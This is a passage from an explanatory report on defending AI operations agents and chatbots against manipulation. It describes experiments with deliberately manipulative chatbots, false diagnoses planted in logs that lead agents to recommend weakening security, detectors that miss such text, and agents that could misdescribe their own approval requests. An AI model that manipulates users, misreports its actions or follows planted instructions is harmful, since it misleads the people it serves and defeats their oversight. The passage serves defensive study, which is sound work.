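Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings that flag manipulation during a conversation. In the first, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them at ten preset points, for example by flattering them or favouring a particular hotel. A separate program monitored the conversation and displayed an animated dog that barked when the program detected manipulation.

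Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations when they had no warnings, and 53.7% when they had warnings they could dismiss. The clearest example was a choice between two hotels, where 50% of the unwarned participants chose the more expensive, lower-rated one, compared with 13% of those who had dismissable warnings. Participants who had to reply in writing to each warning followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

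The second experiment, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), measured beliefs. In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to move them towards a harmful belief. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them began to see labels that identified its manipulative tactics and hidden aims. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw them.

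Both experiments involved everyday decisions, and both show that warnings can work, but a company would also need a reliable way to detect the manipulation. Among participants who saw the dismissable warnings in *AI Watchdog*, the monitoring program raised an average of about four alerts per person on turns where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Smith and colleagues avoided the need for detection by taking the labels from the manipulative chatbot's plan, which nobody would have in a real attack. When they tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their classifier hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

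An operations agent that repeats a planted diagnosis is even harder to detect this way, because it may use no flattery or emotional pressure. It would be more useful to tell the engineer where the diagnosis came from, for example that the only evidence for it is text a visitor submitted. The warning system would not have to decide whether the diagnosis was false, and the engineer would know what to check.

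### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

In *AI Watchdog*, participants could flag any message they considered manipulative, but overall 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages. The dismissable warnings reduced compliance without measurably increasing flagging, so people can resist manipulation without explicitly identifying it.

People can also notice manipulation without resisting it. Participants flagged 14.0% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences or feelings, the highest rate for any message type, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with these messages. Smith and colleagues found that their labels made people less willing to act on the advice, but had a larger effect on how ethical and well-intentioned the chatbot seemed. Even with the labels, participants asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages.

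Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found the same gap in AI agents that operate websites. When the agents recognised a deceptive design, they often put completing the task ahead of avoiding harm. Human supervision made the agents more likely to avoid the deception, but it narrowed the supervisors' attention and increased their mental load. An administrator who watches an operations agent during an outage may face the same difficulty.

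Tests of these defences should therefore record what administrators do as well as whether they become suspicious. Suspicion alone does little to help an engineer who has no other way to restore the web shop. If the assistant must also offer a narrower repair, such as admitting only the shop's own addresses, the engineer can choose it without first proving the diagnosis false.

### What an approval request should show

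Reading a request before approving it works as a defence only if the request describes the action accurately. An agent that writes its own request can misdescribe what it will do.

Digital signatures raise the same problem, because a person may see one document on the screen and sign another. Their designers follow the principle "What You See Is What You Sign", which requires the display to match what the person signs. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents. A trusted program outside the agent examines the actual operation and describes it to the user, whose approval covers only that operation. The agent can still add an explanation, labelled as untrusted.

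The drawback is the number of extra prompts. Weng's prototype would have asked the user about 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal commands because it could not confirm that they were safe.

Weng's method guarantees an accurate description of a change, but the user may still not understand the consequences. At the web shop, the request might correctly state that the change will "allow public network access" to the database. An engineer unfamiliar with that setting needs to be told which machines would gain access, just as Multiview showed participants in Shen and colleagues' tests the effect of each repair. The request should also say how long the change will last and how to reverse it.

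An agent misled by a planted diagnosis can request a harmful change and describe the change accurately but give a false reason for it. The request should therefore state what evidence supports the diagnosis and whether outsiders could have written that evidence. A second approver would need the same information, because otherwise both approvers would be relying on the agent's explanation alone.

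## Defences that work when nobody notices

A company can keep the web shop's database closed even if the engineer and the assistant both believe opening it is the right repair. For example, it can withhold the necessary permission from the engineer or set a rule in its cloud account that blocks the change.

### Limiting the damage instead of detecting the lie

OpenAI argued for this approach in March 2026. Many developers try to protect AI agents with filters that separate prompt injections from harmless text. According to OpenAI, these filters usually miss a fully developed attack. Recognising a plausible false story means detecting a lie, and the filters often lack the context to do that.

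Pasquini and colleagues found the same problem with false diagnoses planted in logs. They ran three detectors over every line that their operations agents read. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. The detectors raised no false alarms on clean text, so running them would do little harm, but a company would still need another defence against this attack.

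OpenAI bases its alternative on customer service. A support worker who can grant refunds will sometimes believe a customer who lies about a missing payment, so the employer uses software to limit refunds regardless of what the worker believes. OpenAI advises anyone who connects a model to other systems to ask what controls a human in the same job should have, and to build those.

If ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to an outside party, a separate mechanism either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says that in most of the attacks it knows of, the model had already refused. Those attacks may not be typical, because OpenAI is less likely to learn of successful ones.

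### Controls for people who err or turn

The human equivalent of an operations agent is an administrator, and guidance on insider threats already describes controls for administrators. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents and drew on them for the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021), which recommends 22 practices. In each incident, a court convicted the insider or found them liable, so the collection is better evidence about deliberate harm than about harm by people who meant well. However, several of the controls work the same way regardless of intent.

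The table applies six controls to the five kinds of weakened defence: a control switched off, access widened, software downgraded, an untrusted source added, and logging or alerts silenced.

| Control | Which weakened defences it stops | Cost during an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Any kind that the engineer has no permission to make | The engineer has to wake someone who has the permission |
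| Separation of duties | Any kind, unless a second person also agrees | Nobody else may be awake |
| Change review | Any kind that the reviewer recognises as harmful | The repair waits for the review |
| Staged rollout with rollback | Mainly bad software, which reaches only a few servers at first | Most customers wait longer for the repair |
| Protected logs | Silenced logging, if the engineer cannot change the log system; other kinds only become easier to find | Very little |
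| Fixed rules | Any kind that someone has described in advance as a forbidden setting | The rule also blocks the change when it is the right repair |

### Least privilege and emergency access

Least privilege means giving people and programs only the access they need for their work. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes how Google applies it. They ask how many of the commands engineers type during an outage could make it worse with a single typo. They recommend replacing general control of a machine with small tools that each do one thing.

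At the web shop, the on-call engineer could have one tool that restarts the payment service and another that restores the previous release. Neither could change who may connect to the database. If the assistant recommended opening up access to it, the engineer would have to ask somebody else, however convincing the assistant's diagnosis was. The engineer and the operations agent both need these limits.

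Gardner and colleagues warn that people who change jobs often keep the access they needed before, and recommend auditing permissions at every change of role and at least once a year. An assistant that gains a new permission after each outage could accumulate access in the same way.

Nobody can predict every fault, so Barrett and colleagues also describe "breakglass" access, which bypasses the authorisation system completely in an emergency. This keeps a strict system usable, but it also gives an attacker a way around the limits. An attacker can flood the shop with faulty requests to create an emergency that justifies breakglass access, then use the planted diagnosis to steer what the engineer does with it.

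Google's teams review emergency access afterwards. A team might go through the previous week's sessions at its weekly meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to spot an odd action. Frequent use often shows that the normal tools lack something. Barrett and colleagues caution that a log entry for the start of an emergency session doesn't show what the engineer did in it, and that reviewers can fall into approving sessions without examining them. With only a weekly review, the database could also stay open for days, so someone needs to check emergency changes to security settings the next morning.

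### Why a second person may add little

Separation of duties divides a sensitive action so that no one can complete it alone. Gardner and colleagues explain that people are less likely to commit a malicious act if they need a colleague's help. This reasoning does not apply to a deceived administrator, who has nothing to hide and will explain the repair to a colleague in good faith. In that case, the control helps only if the colleague reaches a different conclusion.

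One case shows how a safeguard that depends on a second person can fail. A network engineer at a retail company created a remote-access token for an employee who did not exist, but he could not activate it alone. A month after the company fired him, he contacted its IT department under the invented name and persuaded the staff to activate the token. Several months later he used it to delete virtual machines and mailboxes, which cost the company more than $200,000.

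Two reviewers who consult the same assistant have a similar problem. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a reviewer accepts a bad change with probability 0.6. If a second reviewer is equally fallible but judges independently, the probability that both accept it is:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Now suppose that both ask the same assistant whether the change is safe, and that the second reviewer agrees with 90% of the first reviewer's acceptances. The probability becomes:

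0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

A single reviewer would let through 60 of 100 bad changes. An independent second reviewer would stop 24 of those, leaving 36, but one who relies on the same assistant as the first would stop only six. The company pays for two reviewers and waits just as long in both cases. The pair with the shared assistant would match the independent pair if the first reviewer accepted 40% of bad changes instead of 60%, since the second would still accept 90% of those (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36). It may be easier to give the second reviewer separate evidence than to improve the first reviewer that much.

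People can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this in two experiments where people searched images for rare targets. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspectors could not see their partners' marks, they showed no sign of reduced effort. When they could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

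Some earlier studies Cymek reviews are less encouraging. In two aviation studies, pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a study of document checking, people who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. An assistant that has given good advice for months resembles the reliable colleague, so its record may make reviewers less careful. None of these studies involved changes to computer systems, where the size of the effect could differ.

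A company could show the second reviewer the proposed change and the system's current settings, and reveal the assistant's diagnosis only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict. This takes longer than agreeing with a finished explanation. The reviewer may also reject more good changes, since the pairs in Cymek's first experiment raised more false alarms than people working alone.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that small organisations may not have enough staff to separate duties. The web shop has one engineer on call, so it could require a second person to review only the five kinds of weakened defence. It should enforce this in software, because people can easily bypass a rule that exists only as policy. At Meta, such a review might have caught the change that exposed internal data, but only if the reviewer had not relied on the agent's forum post.

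### Change review, rollout and rollback

Change review can continue after the engineer applies the repair. Gardner and colleagues recommend recording an approved configuration for each type of system, including digital fingerprints of its files, and regularly comparing the running systems with that record. Someone other than the person who made a change should check it. At the web shop, the comparison would show in the morning that the database accepts public connections although its approved configuration forbids them. The colleague who sees the difference can ask for an explanation even without suspecting the assistant.

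This check loses its value if someone updates the approved configuration to match the emergency repair. The company then judges later changes against a configuration that leaves the database exposed. Gardner and colleagues also found that some organisations review changes strictly while they build a system and less strictly once it is in use, which is when an operations agent starts to propose repairs.

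Reviewing a change before it takes effect is safer, but it slows the repair. One compromise is to let the on-call engineer make certain changes immediately for a limited time. For example, wider access to a database might last 30 minutes and then end automatically unless a second person extends it. Strangers could still connect during that time, but the database would not stay exposed for months even if everyone forgot about the change.

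In a staged rollout, a company applies a change to a small part of its system and watches the results before it continues. If the assistant recommends an unfamiliar version of the payment module, the shop can install it on one server first. A crash then affects few customers, and malicious code reaches only one machine, though that may be enough for an attacker to steal data.

The shop works normally even when its database is exposed, so the company also has to test for things that should fail. For example, a machine unrelated to the shop could try to connect to the database after every change, and a successful connection would stop the rollout. An engineer has to write this test beforehand, but it then runs automatically, even after a change made at two in the morning.

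Rollback restores the earlier state when a change turns out badly. If the change exposed a database, rollback closes it again but cannot retrieve records that someone has already copied. Rollback can also bring back old flaws, so a company should keep a list of approved versions that its engineers may restore, and remove any version in which somebody finds a serious flaw.

Some damage can only be repaired from a backup. Gardner and colleagues recommend that one person make backups and another restore them, except in an emergency, and that companies test both tasks. They suggest choosing a random date from the archive without announcing it, so that nobody can prepare that backup for the test. The same precaution would help an engineer whose assistant has recommended a destructive repair, because an untested backup may be unusable when the company needs it.

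### Logs that the administrator cannot silence

Gardner and colleagues describe insiders who altered records to hide what they had done or to blame someone else. One programmer at a financial institution planted code that deleted and modified 50,000 financial records, then deleted his command history. The company restored the records from backups, which also preserved evidence of who had written the code.

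A deceived administrator with nothing to hide may still switch off logging because the assistant says it is filling the disk. To prevent this, a company can copy its logs to a separate system that the on-call engineer cannot change. The engineer can still free space on the company's own servers, so the protection hardly gets in the way during an outage. It does not stop other defences from being weakened, but it lets investigators find out when a weakness began and who may have exploited it.

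The company also needs a record of what the assistant read, since the planted text may explain its advice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says that storing the full content of long runs is expensive, and recommends storing identifiers, digital fingerprints and labels, with pointers to the material. The pointers are useful only while the company keeps the original logs. If it deletes the logs after a week, an investigator who discovers the open database a month later may be unable to tell a planted diagnosis from a mistake.

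### Rules that refuse a setting

A fixed rule can block a change without anyone reviewing it. The web shop's rule might be that no database with customer records may accept connections from public networks. The software that enforces the rule checks only the requested setting, not the assistant's diagnosis, so a false explanation cannot influence it.

Similar rules can require a minimum software version, limit installations to approved sources, or prevent anyone from switching off the logs. They work equally well against a compromised assistant, an injected one and an honest mistake. But whoever writes the rules has to foresee the harmful setting. It is easy to forbid public access to a database, and much harder to write a rule that detects when one employee should no longer be able to read a particular folder.

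A fixed rule also blocks the change on the rare night when that change is the right repair. Somebody must be able to suspend the rule, and an attacker will then try to work a reason for suspending it into the false account of the problem. If the on-call engineer can suspend the rule alone, doing so becomes one more step in the assistant's instructions. Giving that power to someone else slows the repair but preserves the protection.

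Developers have begun to build such limits into AI agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system for cloud engineering that restricts an agent's identity, permissions and available actions, and isolates its work. In tests, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a recorded failure after a limited number of attempts. Stopping after a failure keeps the agent from trying ever riskier repairs but leaves the fault for a human to fix.

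### How AIOpsShield removes planted text

A company can also prevent the assistant from reading the attacker's story. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to do this for telemetry, in response to their own attack. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini compare AIOpsShield to the long-standing rule that a website must clean whatever a visitor types before using it.

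AIOpsShield does most of its work before the agent goes into service:

1. It lists the places where the application accepts input. The company's engineers can add any that the automatic search missed.
2. It sends a unique marker through every input field it has found, often in requests that cause errors.
3. It searches the logs, measurements and request traces for the marker. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider could have put text.
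4. It builds a template for each type of entry that contains the marker. The template separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, and labels the parts that outsiders can fill.
5. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces outsiders' text with neutral labels.

If an attacker tries to log in with a false diagnosis as the username, the log records that no user of that name exists. The agent receives this entry with "User#12" in place of the diagnosis, but it can still see the time, the error and the program that reported it.

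The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can tell whether one username caused 50 errors or 50 usernames caused one each. The original log remains unchanged for human investigators.

A language model writes the templates for loosely structured entries. AIOpsShield makes these templates harder to evade by replacing the marker with five different random strings and requiring one template that fits all five. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the templates, because an automatically written one may not fit every possible input.

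The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking system and 132 for the astronomy shop. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. This is a strong result, but the repeated attacks were unlikely to reach a field that the set-up had missed, because AIOpsShield finds writable fields with the same search and flooding software that the attack uses. An attacker with a different method might find such a field, although Pasquini and colleagues reasonably argue that defenders have an advantage because they can read their own application's code.

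To test whether removing visitors' text makes an agent worse at its job, the researchers gave an agent 12 tasks, three times each, with and without AIOpsShield. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the protection and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But every task involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, faults that don't depend on what a visitor typed. If the web shop's payment module crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, the agent would see only "Customer#7" in place of the name and could miss the cause. An engineer could still find it in the original log.

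AIOpsShield does not protect a field that is missing from its templates, and it may not fully clean entries without a regular structure. A software update can add new kinds of log entry, so the company would need to repeat the set-up after updates. AIOpsShield also cannot protect the agent from a malicious tool, a poisoned runbook or a web page, because none of these is telemetry from the application. Nor does it prevent mistakes the agent makes without an attacker. If the database's own restriction did cause the outage, the agent may still recommend opening the database to everyone after reading a clean log.

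The method is also harder to apply where outsiders' text matters. Choi and colleagues tested a different kind of cleaning, which removes punctuation that could make a stranger's text look like a trusted record. It reduced successful attacks but made the models much less useful, because web addresses and file names need the same punctuation. A security assistant has a more basic problem, because it has to read a visitor's request to judge whether it was an attack.

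Pandey and Bhujang tried several defences on such an assistant. Without a real defence, planted text succeeded in 26.6% of attempts on average. Structured prompts reduced this to 17.3%, cleaning the input to 13.2%, and restricting the form of the answer to 11.8%. When the assistant's task was to recommend a response, one type of planted text still worked 20% of the time under the strongest defence, leading the assistant to recommend no action on a confirmed attack.

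### An assistant with a fixed list of actions

Even if a security assistant has to read an attacker's words, a company can limit what the assistant does next. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built an assistant that responds to security alerts but cannot write commands. It chooses from a fixed list of actions: block an internet address, stop a running program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a prepared template. It supplies only the details, such as which address to block.

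Separate software checks that the action is on the list of allowed actions and that the details have the right form. It then writes the command itself and scans it for forbidden programs and suspicious characters. An attacker who completely convinces the model can therefore influence which action it chooses and the target of that action, but cannot make it run a command the attacker wrote.

Koutidis and colleagues tested the list with 54 alerts from three staged attacks. The assistant proposed 41 actions:

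- 36 correctly blocked the address of an attacker who was guessing passwords.
- One tried to stop a malicious program but named the wrong target, in a form that the software would have rejected.
- Four blocked an address in a case of account abuse, where the assistant never proposed disabling the account.

The system ran in a mode that required human approval, and it carried out none of the 41 actions. The test therefore shows how the list limits an assistant's proposals, but not what would happen if the system acted on them.

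The paper's most prominent result, a rise in detection of injections from 25.0% to 94.5%, comes from a second layer, not the fixed list. This layer is a screening program that reads text on its way to and from the model. Koutidis and colleagues gave the model 200 malicious texts disguised as log entries, with and without the screen. The screen wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 ordinary log lines, but it raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Putting a small, fast model in front of the screen reduced that time to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

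The 94.5% would probably not hold for a planted diagnosis. The malicious texts came from public collections of prompts that try to make chatbots break their rules, and some were disguised with unusual characters or encoding. Such texts stand out in a log. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted read like technical explanations, and the detectors they tested missed nearly all of them. The fixed list is more dependable than the screen because it still applies when the screen misses an attack.

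But the list still allows some actions that weaken defences. Stopping a program is a sensible response to malware, but the same action could stop the program that writes the logs. Blocking an address could cut the web shop off from its payment provider. The software checks the form of a target, but a wrong target can pass that check.

*PocketAgents* (2026) describes a similar system that also requires every target the model names to appear in the telemetry it received during that session. This would catch a target the model had invented, but not one an attacker had mentioned in a log entry. The paper lists cleaning the evidence as one of the next priorities.

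### Whether tight limits leave a useful assistant

Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containing an attack over repairing a system. Installing an update or restoring an earlier configuration would require a longer list or a human's approval. Those are routine repairs for an operations agent, so an agent limited to the same list could do little about most outages.

The main objection to OpenAI's argument is that every limit that prevents a harmful repair may also prevent a necessary one. A company buys an operations agent to end outages while its engineers sleep. If the agent has to wake an engineer each time, the company may do better with an ordinary alarm.

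The comparison with refunds also understates the drawbacks of the limits. An employer can allow small refunds and accept a small loss when a customer lies. But no amount of public access to a database is harmless, because a single stranger can copy every record. The company has to refuse the change altogether, and so loses the benefit on nights when the change would have been right.

Many repairs have a narrower version, such as allowing only the application's own addresses in Samaddar's test. A company can also let an agent act freely where mistakes are easy to reverse. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend sorting access by risk, so that strict controls apply only where a mistake would be serious. Limits on changes also do not affect the reading that makes up much of an agent's work, such as the reading the AWS agent did for the Kiro team.

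If no narrower repair exists, the company has to choose between a longer outage and a greater risk to its data. A fixed rule requires managers to make that choice in advance, when they have time to consult the people who know what the database contains. Without a rule, the engineer makes the choice alone at night, on the assistant's advice, while customers are unable to pay.

Better models could eventually make some limits unnecessary. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human, but says that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. Even such a model might not know that an old setting is all that protects a database if nobody wrote that down.
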